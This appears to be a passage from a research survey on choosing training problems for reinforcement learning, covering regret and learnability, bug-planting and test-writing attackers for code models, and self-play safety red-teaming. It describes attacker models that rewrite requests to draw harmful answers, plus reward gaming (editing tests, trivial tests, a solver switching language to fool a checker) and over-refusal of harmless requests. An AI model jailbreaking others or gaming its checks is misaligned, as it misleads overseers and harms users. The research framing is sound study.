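Rutherford and colleagues checked how the estimates behave in practice. Their solver had to steer a simulated wheeled robot to a goal without hitting walls, using readings from a laser range finder. They took the best solver trained by replay with maximum Monte Carlo and collected 2,500 levels, split evenly among ten bins by the solver's pass rate. They then ran the solver on the levels again and compared each level's regret estimates with its pass rate and learnability.

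Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and had a slight positive correlation with the pass rate, whereas true regret falls as the pass rate rises. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that it gave high priority to many mastered levels. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the predictions were poor because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

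The levels that each method stored during training support the same conclusion. The solver's average pass rate on them was about 85% for replay and at least 94% for ACCEL. Their average learnability was only 0.01 or 0.02, hardly better than the 0.01 from choosing levels at random.

Their replacement, Sampling For Learnability, skips the predictions and measures the pass rate p directly. In the robot task, it lets the current solver attempt 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), trains on those for 50 updates and then draws a new set. The selected levels had an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25.

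To test whether this made solvers more reliable, Rutherford and colleagues looked at each solver's worst results:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels and make sure that every one is solvable.
2. Let the solver attempt each level ten times, and select the fraction on which it does worst.
3. Let it attempt those levels again, and report only the new results.

The third step matters because some levels will be selected in step 2 through bad luck. On the robot task, all methods had similar averages over the 10,000 levels, but the solver trained on learnable levels did clearly better on its worst levels. It also did better on its worst levels in a standard maze task, even though most methods were about equal on mazes designed by people. Reporting only an average can therefore hide the benefit.

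The comparison also included an oracle that scored levels by 1 − p and drew only from levels known to be solvable. For those levels, 1 − p is essentially true regret, and the oracle matched Sampling For Learnability. When Rutherford and colleagues used the same score to choose from all levels, it did poorly because it selected unsolvable ones. Without the restriction to solvable levels, 1 − p is just the pure adversary's reward. Regret therefore seems to be a sound target in this task, and the problem seems to be how it is estimated. Replacing maximum Monte Carlo with learnability also improved replay and ACCEL.

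Excluding levels with a pass rate of 0 or 1 accounts for only part of the benefit. Scoring the remaining levels equally, much as DAPO does for language models, still beat the earlier methods, but by less than scoring them by p(1 − p) did. Moving the score's peak from a pass rate of 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best result on the robot task, while a peak at 0.99 did badly.

The extra attempts add little time because the simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel. Training one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL. With several robots, training took 25 hours instead of 18, so part of the advantage there may come from extra computation. Sampling takes much more computation for language models, as the LILO experiments showed.

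### Where regret and learnability disagree

The next table compares the pure adversary's reward, true regret and learnability. It assumes that success scores 1, failure scores 0, and a perfect solver would always solve every problem except the impossible one.

| Problem | Pass rate p | Low score, 1 − p | True regret | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
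| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Usually solved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Always solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret and learnability disagree most about solvable problems that the solver has never solved. These problems have the highest possible regret, because the solver lacks something it could in principle learn. But their learnability is zero, because attempts that all fail don't show the solver what to do differently. Regret is therefore a better guide than learnability to what a solver lacks, but a worse guide to what it can learn from its own attempts.

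The practical estimates of regret agree with learnability here. If the solver has never succeeded on a level, its highest past reward is zero, and maximum Monte Carlo can't distinguish the level from an impossible one. PAIRED can only if the antagonist has solved it.

### When regret can't be reduced

High regret doesn't always mean that there is something left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the solver can't see which. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so guessing averages 0. A solver that happened to turn the correct way would score 1, which makes the regret of guessing 1 in either version of the maze, and practice can't reduce it in both.

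Suppose the generator can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. Regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret will eventually choose only T-shaped mazes. By the theorem, the solver then has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but it may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

Learnability has the same weakness, because a solver that guesses is right half the time, the success rate at which learnability is highest. True regret would be zero for a coin tossed after the guess, but it fails in the T-shaped maze because the answer already exists and is only hidden from the solver.

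Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, which trains the solver in stages. The first stage minimises worst-case regret as usual. The solver then keeps its behaviour in every situation it could meet on the levels used so far, and a new generator searches for high regret among levels that the solver can tell apart from those. Each further stage repeats this with the remaining levels. In theory, worst-case regret stays the same on the earlier levels and either stays the same or improves on the remaining ones.

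One experiment used a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The generator could reveal the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the reward by ten. Regret was therefore almost 20 for guessing at a hidden lever, but could never exceed 2 for a visible one. Replay trained almost entirely on hidden levers, and its solver did little better than guessing even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's solver chose the correct lever every time it was visible. Both solvers found a hidden lever about one time in 64, the best possible rate.

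Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no solver could remove, and had replay use the true regret instead of an estimate. They note that stalling hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates are too inaccurate to identify levels with this kind of regret. Better estimates could therefore make stalling more common. ReMiDi also needs to know which situations could occur on earlier levels, which is often hard to determine outside a simple simulation.

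### Finding cases where the solver has learned the wrong goal

A search for regret can also expose a solver that is capable but pursues the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the same behaviour satisfies both the intended goal and some other goal in almost all of training, and the solver learns the other one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse whose cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner looks well trained, but it fails when the cheese is somewhere else.

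Ordinary training gives little incentive to correct a mouse that always runs to the corner. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one level out of a thousand, this behavior lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may produce such a mouse. But a generator that searches for high regret would concentrate on the unusual levels, where the mouse might lose the whole reward.

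Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a matching guarantee for solvers that can see the whole level. A perfect solver of this kind would have no regret on any level, so if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the solver's average regret is at most ε on any mix of levels, however rare those levels were in training.

They tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of levels that distinguish the two goals. With ordinary training on random levels, the mouse kept running to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. All versions of replay and ACCEL learned the right goal when the share was 1%, and some did so at lower shares. One version of ACCEL used exact regret, which a graph algorithm calculated for each level. It was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

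In one world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ACCEL did worse than random levels when it used an estimate of regret instead of the exact value. The estimate was the best reward so far on a level minus the current average. In the levels that mattered, chests were scarce and the mouse rarely got a high reward by chance, so the best reward so far was a poor estimate of the best possible reward. ACCEL's edits then produced more of the wrong levels.

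These experiments didn't test learnability. If a mouse always ran to the corner and never came across cheese placed elsewhere, the levels with cheese outside the corner would have maximum regret and no learnability. A filter based on p(1 − p) would discard them, even though they reveal the mouse's mistake. The guarantee holds only if the generator can produce the unusual levels and the reward is correct on them.

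### Regret and language models

Recent research on simulated agents uses both regret and learnability. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a new regret estimate that finds challenging levels better than earlier ones, and a generator that gets more frequent feedback while it builds a level. The combination consistently beats existing methods, especially in larger environments. *TRACED* (2025) offers another regret estimate, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability.

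For language models, LILO adopted learnability rather than regret. Foster and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to use prioritised level replay with language models, which did not improve on PPO. Regret estimates based on step-by-step predictions are also awkward to use with GRPO, which doesn't make such predictions.

PAIRED's estimate needs only scores, and the solver can act as its own antagonist. If each attempt scores 0 or 1, the best score in a group minus the average is 1 − s when at least one attempt succeeds, and 0 when none does. This is exactly the difficulty reward in Absolute Zero, so its generator already maximises a rough estimate of regret. With G attempts, the estimate averages

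1 − p − (1 − p)^G.

With two attempts, this reward averages p(1 − p), which is learnability. As the number of attempts G grows, the average approaches 1 − p, which is the true regret if a perfect solver would always succeed. At a pass rate of 0.1, the reward averages 0.09 with two attempts, 0.47 with eight and 0.90 with 64.

Extra attempts can't help when the solver has essentially no chance of success, because the best score in the group is zero whether or not the problem is solvable. A stronger model could replace the antagonist and identify some of the solvable problems, but the solver would still need a way to learn from them.

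## Attackers that plant bugs or write inputs that cause failures

In the maze and robot experiments, the simulator was so fast that developers could let the solver attempt thousands of random levels and keep the few worth training on. Random search takes much more compute when the solver is a language model, which can need a long session of reading and editing code for a single programming task. If an attacker's problems expose real weaknesses more often than random ones do, the solver wastes fewer attempts.

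### Why failures are worth finding

A failure is useful for training only if the problem is solvable, a checker can recognise a correct answer, and practice on the problem improves the solver on the target problems. When all three conditions hold, a confirmed failure identifies something the solver could learn but hasn't yet. Such failures become rarer in random samples as the solver improves, so an attacker should become more valuable as training goes on.

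An attacker could find useful problems in fewer attempts than random generation. As an invented example, suppose 2% of random candidates are useful and checking each one takes eight attempts. Finding one useful problem then takes 8/0.02 = 400 attempts on average. If 40% of an attacker's problems are useful, it takes only 8/0.4 = 20. The attacker saves 380 attempts per useful problem, but training it also takes compute. If training takes as much compute as a million attempts, the savings exceed it after about 2,600 useful problems.

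The saving depends heavily on how often random candidates are useful. If 20% of them were, finding each useful problem would take 40 attempts, and the attacker would save only 20. It would then need to produce 50,000 useful problems to recover the same million attempts.

In this example, a problem is useful if the solver's eight attempts include both successes and failures. An attacker that only tries to make the solver fail can easily produce problems that the solver never solves. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in software written in four programming languages and had a 30-billion-parameter model attempt each repair four times. Of 63 groups of attempts, 47 contained only failures, 3 only successes and 13 a mix of both. Each mixed group therefore took about 19 attempts to obtain, close to the invented figure for a good attacker. However, most of the 13 mixed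 groups came from a few of the original software issues, which limited their variety.

### Self-play SWE-RL: planting bugs in real software

The most ambitious system of this kind is Self-play SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues built at Meta. One model with 32 billion parameters plays both attacker and solver under different prompts. It starts with working copies of real software projects and nothing else. Nobody tells it what needs fixing, which tests exist or how to run them. Each round has six steps:

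1. The attacker explores a project, finds tests that pass, and writes a script to run them and another to read the results.
2. It damages the code, either by removing substantial parts of it or by undoing past changes recorded in the project's history. It then makes small repairs so that the project still runs.
3. It deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the damage, and saves those edits separately.
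4. A series of automatic checks accepts or rejects the bug.
5. The solver receives the damaged project with the weakened tests, along with a list of edits that would restore the tests. It has to change the code so that the restored tests pass.
6. The system puts back the original test files and runs them. An attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

The system deletes the project's history before the solver starts, so the solver can't cheat by looking up the old code. Restoring the test files in the last step keeps the solver from passing by editing the tests instead of fixing the code.

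Automatic checks replace much of the human review. Enough tests must pass on the original code, and enough of those must fail once the bug is added. The bug must change a minimum number of files, and weakening the tests must hide at least some of the failures. The system also restores the damaged files one at a time and rejects the bug unless restoring each file makes at least one failing test pass. This stops the attacker from padding a bug with irrelevant changes, but it also excludes bugs where no failing test passes until two files are fixed together.

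Wei and colleagues also reuse the solver's mistakes. When a repair fails, the system can save the resulting code as a new bug for the solver to fix in a fresh session. Bugs made by removing code mostly teach the solver to rebuild what is missing, whereas a failed repair is more like a programmer's mistake. The system doesn't turn failed repairs of these new bugs into further bugs, because those would be more likely to overlap with existing ones. No published comparison isolates the effect of the reused mistakes, so their contribution is unknown.

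After 150 updates on 512 GPUs, the model scored 10.4 percentage points higher than it had before any reinforcement learning on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points higher on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained a baseline on the same projects, using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The self-play model scored higher than this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. The benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, which self-play had never used, so what the solver learned carried over to a new format.

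The lead over the human-data baseline is less certain than the improvement over the starting model. Wei and colleagues estimate that comparisons on SWE-bench Verified have about 2 points of noise, and successive measurements of one training run aren't independent. Training also eventually became unstable, and the model produced gibberish. An attempt to have the model write issue descriptions in ordinary language failed because the descriptions copied the tests, contradicted themselves or all followed the same pattern.

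Self-play SWE-RL helped much less when Liang and colleagues reimplemented it for their own comparison. Their model went from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a gain about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. This doesn't contradict the original result, because they started from only 101 software issues and used a different model, already tuned to follow instructions. But it suggests that the large gains depend on the starting model, the scale of training or the range of projects.

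### What made the planted bugs useful

Wei and colleagues compared several versions of their system on the 1,231 tasks from both benchmarks. A model trained only to plant bugs got worse at fixing them. A model trained only to repair bugs improved less than one trained to do both, even though the bugs it trained on were all valid, solvable and free of duplicates. Those bugs came from earlier self-play runs and didn't change as the solver improved.

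Wei and colleagues conclude that training needs a continuing supply of new bugs. That is plausible, but the repair-only model also missed the practice that planting bugs provides, such as finding the right tests and working out which code they depend on. Separating the two explanations would require training a solver only on repairs while a second model kept supplying new bugs.

How much the solver learned also depended on the attacker's instructions. An attacker prompted only to plant bugs mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least from these. Prompting the attacker to remove large pieces of code worked better. Combining these removals with bugs based on the project's history worked best, probably because the history contains more varied and realistic mistakes.

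The attacker's difficulty reward, by contrast, contributed almost nothing, since the solver improved nearly as much when every valid bug earned the same reward. This seriously weakens the argument that attackers help by finding the solver's weaknesses. The checks confirm that a bug breaks the software, but they don't measure whether the solver would struggle to fix it. Most of the benefit therefore came from having substantial, varied and checkable bugs, and hardly any came from aiming them at this particular solver.

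The example of attempts per useful bug suggests one explanation. If good instructions already make 30% of the bugs useful, each useful bug takes about 27 attempts. Training the attacker until 40% are useful reduces that only to 20. Pass-rate feedback could matter more when the untrained attacker rarely finds a useful problem, as in the 2% example. The experiment also covers only one model and one form of reward, so feedback with more information than a single noisy number might still help. For now, the best-known example of an attacker that improves general programming ability is weak evidence that targeting failures helps.

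### A known fix is not always within reach

A planted bug always has at least one fix, because undoing the attacker's changes restores working code. This is an advantage over maths questions that a model invents, which may have no answer. But the solver learns from its own attempts only if some of them succeed, and in Liang and colleagues' experiment the solver failed every attempt on three quarters of the bugs.

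Liang and colleagues gave those 47 bugs to a stronger model to see how many it could fix. In four attempts at each bug, it fixed 17 at least once and 9 of those at least twice. Neither model fixed the other 30, although a correct repair existed for each. More attempts might have fixed some of the 30, but counting every bug with a known fix as useful would greatly overstate how many useful bugs the attacker produced.

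### Writing tests that break programs

An attacker can also keep the problem unchanged and make the checker stricter by finding inputs on which the solver's program fails. Suppose the solver writes eight programs for one problem and all of them pass its three original tests, so every advantage is zero. If the attacker finds a new test that three of the programs fail, the measured pass rate falls from 1 to 5/8, and the solver can learn from the problem again. Some problems at the learnability frontier therefore look mastered because their tests are too weak.

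*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write programs and a second to write tests that break them. For each problem, the first model writes eight programs. The second model reads each program and writes sets of five tests for it, with expected outputs. The system runs a reference solution on the same inputs. If the second model predicted the wrong output, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output. It discards tests that crash the reference solution.

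Half of the attacker's reward depends on the share of its tests that are valid, and the other half on how often the programs fail them. The second half has no penalty for tests that every program fails. This is safe because the reference solution has to pass every test, but it would be a flaw in a generator that might write impossible problems. Similarly, Rutherford and colleagues' oracle for simulated robots could safely choose the levels with the lowest pass rates because all the levels were solvable.

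Wang and colleagues used two separate models because a single model that could read its own programs while writing their tests could earn easy rewards by making the tests trivial. Earlier systems avoided this by hiding the program from the test writer, but the tests then tended to miss bugs specific to that program. Code-A1 also keeps the tests that earlier programs failed and includes them in later rewards, so the solver can't earn a high reward by passing the new tests while failing the old ones.

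Code-A1 matched or exceeded training on human-written tests for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The attacker also improved with training, and the 3-billion-parameter version scored 15.29 on a combined measure of test quality, slightly above the 14.72 of an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The method replaces human-written tests, but it still needs a correct reference solution for each of its 9,688 training problems.

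In *ACE* (2026), one model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs that break them. *ACE* judges the inputs only by how the programs behave when run, so the model doesn't have to predict correct outputs. *ATGen* (2025) reverses the usual roles by training a model to write tests while a second model supplies faulty programs. Each new program has to pass the latest test and still be wrong, so the test writer has to find increasingly subtle faults.

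### When the bugs stop resembling real ones

A bug can pass every validity check and still be irrelevant, because programmers would accidentally make only a few of the many changes that can break a program. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, tested whether this matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plant and repair bugs in short Python programs, and rewarded the attacker for bugs that the solver fixed in some but not all of its four attempts.

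As intended, the attacker's bugs became harder for a frozen solver to repair, and the solver became better at repairing a frozen attacker's bugs. Choi and colleagues then tested the solver on bugs that people had planted, bugs in model-written code that people had edited, and mistakes that two language models had made while attempting the tasks. Every source used the same 127 programming tasks, so only the bugs differed. The solver did better on these bugs early in training but later got worse, especially on the ones that people had written or edited. The solver was still learning to fix its own attacker's bugs, which had become less and less like real ones.

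Choi and colleagues corrected this with 900 reference bugs from the same sources as the test, but from different tasks. They gave the attacker a bonus for bugs similar to the reference bugs, which they also mixed into the solver's training.

| Training method | Average share of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Ordinary self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with reference bugs mixed in | 29.5% |
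| Self-play with a bonus for similarity | 30.9% |
| Self-play with both | 36.1% |

Some of the improvement may have come from the reference bugs, which were much like the bugs in the test. But a solver that trained on the same reference bugs with a frozen attacker fixed only 27.9% of the test bugs, so they can't explain all of it. Most of the improvement over ordinary self-play was on mistakes made by language models. On bugs that people had planted in human-written code, the success rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of fewer than two tasks.

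Planted bugs therefore seem to need some connection to real examples to be relevant. Wei and colleagues used the histories of real projects, and Choi and colleagues used a collection of known bugs. In both cases, changing what the bugs looked like made a clearer difference than finely adjusting their difficulty has so far been shown to make.

### People as attackers

Researchers used people as attackers before they trained models for the job. In adversarial data collection, a person tries to write examples, such as questions, that a model gets wrong. Researchers hoped that training on these examples would stop the model from relying on superficial patterns.

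*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment in which some workers wrote questions that fooled a model and others wrote questions without a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets than models trained on the other questions, but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources.

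Those workers supplied data for a single comparison, whereas *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) followed data collection over 20 rounds. Ordinary examples worked better at first, but the model's accuracy on the test soon stopped improving with them. Adversarial examples worked better in the long run, especially when the researchers updated the model after every round so that people were always attacking the latest version. This fits the argument that searching for failures becomes worthwhile once ordinary examples rarely cause them, since a weak model fails often enough without a search.

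### Training attackers and defenders for safety

Safety researchers also look for failures. In red-teaming, they search for prompts that lead a model to give harmful answers. At first people did most of this by hand, and from 2022 researchers also trained language models to attack a fixed model. Developers collected the successful attacks, trained the model to resist them, and repeated the process.

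*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows one weakness of attacking a fixed model. The attacker settled on a single tactic for 86% of its prompts. When the model under attack also kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. In Self-RedTeam, the paper's system, one model plays both the attacker and the defender, which is the safety-trained solver. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a separate model judges the answer.

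A defender that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, but it is useless. Self-RedTeam therefore mixes harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers and penalizes the defender for refusing the harmless ones. *MAGIC* (2026) uses the same equal mix to protect general ability, but trains the attacker and defender in turns, freezing one while the other learns.

Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the judge. This guarantee covers only safety, so a defender that always refused would also meet it. Real training may never reach such an equilibrium.

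In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender as separate models in a system called AdvGame. They argue that a model able to write attacks on request is already unsafe, so the defender shouldn't learn to do it. The attacker wins if the defender refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one, so it has to look for cases where the defender misjudges whether a request is harmful. They didn't reward the attacker for every poor answer, because it could then win by making the defender produce nonsense.

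### Whether safety attackers improve general ability

Both groups measured more than safety. The table compares each model before and after training. MMLU tests knowledge, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a model to judge answers to ordinary requests. The last two columns use harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, and many of the harmless ones resemble attacks.

| System and model | MMLU | Instruction following | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Harmful requests: harmful answers | Harmless requests answered |
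|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 78.9 → 78.9 | 80.4 → 74.3 | 36.9 → 38.1 | – | 74% → 37% | 99% → 97% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 → 67.6 | 77.3 → 69.3 | 24.7 → 21.4 | – | 68% → 21% | 98% → 94% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 29.4 → 30.7 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 55.5 → 61.3 | 70% → 9% | 100% → 94% |
| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 → 69.1 | 28.2 → 26.4 | 29.9 → 32.8 | 33.6 → 41.0 | 59% → 6% | 99% → 70% |

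(The two systems' instruction-following scores come from different benchmarks, and their safety scores from different judges.)

All four models gave far fewer harmful answers, and their knowledge scores barely changed. Instruction following fell in three of the four. The AdvGame version of Llama also refused almost a third of the harmless requests in the last column, but the share it answered rose from 84% to 88% on XSTest, a set of plain requests that sound dangerous but aren't.

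Self-RedTeam's results also depend on extra training with ordinary conversations. Without it, Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Llama refused nearly half of the harmless requests that resembled attacks in another version, where the models didn't reason before replying. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama model with Self-RedTeam's public code and found larger losses than Liu and colleagues had. Its MMLU score fell from 69.3 to 64.8 and its Arena-Hard score from 33.6 to 13.6. The side effects evidently vary a lot with the details of training.

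These attackers are arguably tools for general capability too. The same training loop improves programming, and a model that can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one is more useful as well as safer. Both AdvGame models improved on Arena-Hard, by 5.8 and 7.4 points. Developers can also reuse such an attacker to find weaknesses in other models. Allowed ten tries per request, AdvGame's attacker got a harmful answer from the original Qwen model on 56% of a standard set of requests, which is comparable to specialised attack methods.

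The opposing view is that these attackers improve only what they attack. The best evidence comes from Paulus and colleagues, who trained their Qwen defender against an attacker that learned only the required format. That defender scored 61.8 on Arena-Hard, compared with 61.3 for one trained against a fully trained attacker, so the search for failures can't explain the improvement on Arena-Hard. A likelier cause is the rest of the training, which rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests. The trained attacker did improve safety, cutting the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 17% to 9%.

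Self-RedTeam's results are similar. Liu and colleagues compared it with a defender that trained on a fixed set of prompts, and gave both the same kind of ordinary conversations. On Qwen2.5-14B, training the attacker lowered the share of harmful answers from 51% to 37%. Instruction following was almost identical, at 74.6% with the fixed prompts and 74.3% with the attacker. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 2.6 points higher with the attacker, but 1.5 points lower without the ordinary conversations, so training the attacker had no consistent effect on chat quality.

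This evidence favors the second view for the systems tested so far. The tests could have missed some benefits, because a few hundred updates on safety conversations are unlikely to change scores on knowledge questions, and neither group was trying to improve general ability. But training the attacker clearly helped in one area, resistance to further attacks, where the target problems also come from someone searching for failures. Kaushik and colleagues found the same pattern with human attackers. For ordinary programming, where nobody chooses the problems to defeat the solver, Wei and colleagues got nearly the same improvement without rewarding the attacker for the solver's failures.

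## Broken questions, wrong answer keys and chance

A problem can have a middling pass rate for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. The outcome may be random, the question may be ambiguous, the answer key may be wrong, or the checker may be unreliable. A filter that selects for middling pass rates keeps such problems, even without a generator exploiting the measure.

### How useless problems come to look learnable

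Foster and colleagues acknowledge that guessing a coin flip has maximum learnability even though there may be nothing to learn. If the checker tosses a fresh coin for every attempt, the question stays at the top of the ranking for the rest of training. If the answer key is fixed at "heads", the solver learns to answer "heads" and the question soon counts as mastered, although the solver has only memorised one toss.

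Ambiguous questions can do more harm. The answer to "How many days are there between Monday and Friday?" is three if only the days in between count, and four if Friday counts too. If the key is four and the solver reads the question each way half the time, the update teaches it that a reasonable reading is a mistake. A question with no valid answer has a similar effect if its key is an answer the solver sometimes gives.

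If the solver never gives the answer in a wrong key, every attempt fails and the problem contributes nothing to training. If the key matches a common mistake, such as a dropped minus sign, some attempts are marked correct and the update reinforces the mistake. Selecting problems at the frontier therefore removes many harmless wrong keys but keeps the ones that match the solver's errors.

### A checker that errs 20% of the time

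Suppose the solver always answers a problem correctly, but the checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of attempts. The measured pass rate s averages 0.8, and the problem appears to have a learnability of 0.16. In groups of eight attempts, the checker accepts all eight only 17% of the time, so 83% of groups appear to contain both right and wrong answers. A filter that selects problems with pass rates between 20% and 80% keeps this one about half the time, even though the solver has mastered it.

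If the checker rejects one of the eight attempts, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about −2.65, although it is as good as the other seven. The accepted and rejected attempts differ only by chance, so μ₊ − μ₋ in the gradient formula is zero and these updates cancel out over many groups. But the update from any single group is pure noise, and the problem has taken the place of a useful one.

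More generally, let a be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a correct one. If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, a true pass rate of p is measured on average as a + (1 − a − b)p, and the gradient of that average is (1 − a − b)∇p. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses J for the factor 1 − a − b. The table shows the effect when a and b are both 20% (J = 0.6).

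| True pass rate p | Average measured pass rate | True learnability | Apparent learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |

The checker's errors shrink every gradient to 60% of its true size. They harm problem selection more, because they shrink the gap in learnability between the best problem and a useless one from 0.25 to 0.09.

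*Rate or Fate?* models noisy checkers with the same two error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the solver learns more slowly when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. In another experiment in their survey, which reversed verdicts at random, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. The example above may explain the difference. If the solver gets every attempt right, reversing the whole group still leaves eight identical scores and no update, but reversing one verdict makes the group look informative.

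Real checkers don't err independently on each attempt. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight attempts at maths problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in the same group. Part of this correlation may arise because attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. If a checker can't recognise the correct answer in any form, all eight attempts fail and the solver learns nothing from the group. If it accepts 1/2 but not 0.5, and the solver writes both, the solver learns to write 1/2. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker rejected answers in English and the solver learned to reply in Chinese.

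### What the errors cost

Some earlier experiments suggested that models learn maths almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the keys from one of these experiments and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Without those, a model trained entirely on wrong keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

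The wrong keys were mistakes that the same model had made earlier, so they were the kind most likely to appear at the frontier. When half the keys were wrong, DAPO's dynamic sampling did no better than plain GRPO, as expected, since it checks only whether the results vary. Random numbers as keys did even more damage and left the model below its starting accuracy. This is surprising, since a random number rarely matches any attempt. Part of the reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a single lucky match among 16 attempts an advantage of about 3.9.

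Wrong answer keys are also common in real datasets. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions to be translated into database queries, and corrected the 372 that had errors. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

In software tasks, hidden tests serve as the answer key. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real projects. They used two strong language models to look for tests that would reject a correct fix, and counted a suspected fault only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that followed the task description. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged were faulty.

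In one task, the description called for a warning but didn't specify the wording, while the test required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the original sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording.

Among tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model failed in all eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The tasks it never solved had hardly affected training, so dropping them does little to fix the problem. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of all mixed groups (those with both passing and failing attempts), whether or not the never-solved tasks were dropped.

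| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

These figures are averages over three runs, and on each benchmark some runs on the original tasks scored higher than some on the audited ones. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that could be solved, so the better tests may not explain the whole gain. Still, Zhang and colleagues matched the original and audited sets in size and difficulty, and the pass-rate filter didn't produce the same improvement.

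### What each source of answers can catch

**Execution** gives reliable answers to questions about what a program does. Absolute Zero runs each program twice, which also catches most randomness, although a program that simulates a fair coin toss will give the same result both times in half of cases. Execution is less reliable when a test suite decides whether a program is correct, because a wrong program can pass every test. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, about a quarter of the distinct fixes that passed were wrong. New tests that caught a quarter of these wrong fixes had no detectable effect on benchmark scores, but the benchmarks may miss an improvement because their own tests can also accept wrong fixes.

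**Proof assistants** such as Lean rule out invalid proofs, but they can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. A statement with contradictory assumptions is trivially provable, and one with a missing assumption may be impossible to prove. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults of these and other kinds, 398 of them confirmed by machine.

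A source document, as in SPICE, gives the generator a factual basis for its answer. The document doesn't help if it is wrong, the generator misreads it, or the question omits context the solver needs. It also confirms less of the answer when the question requires more reasoning beyond the text.

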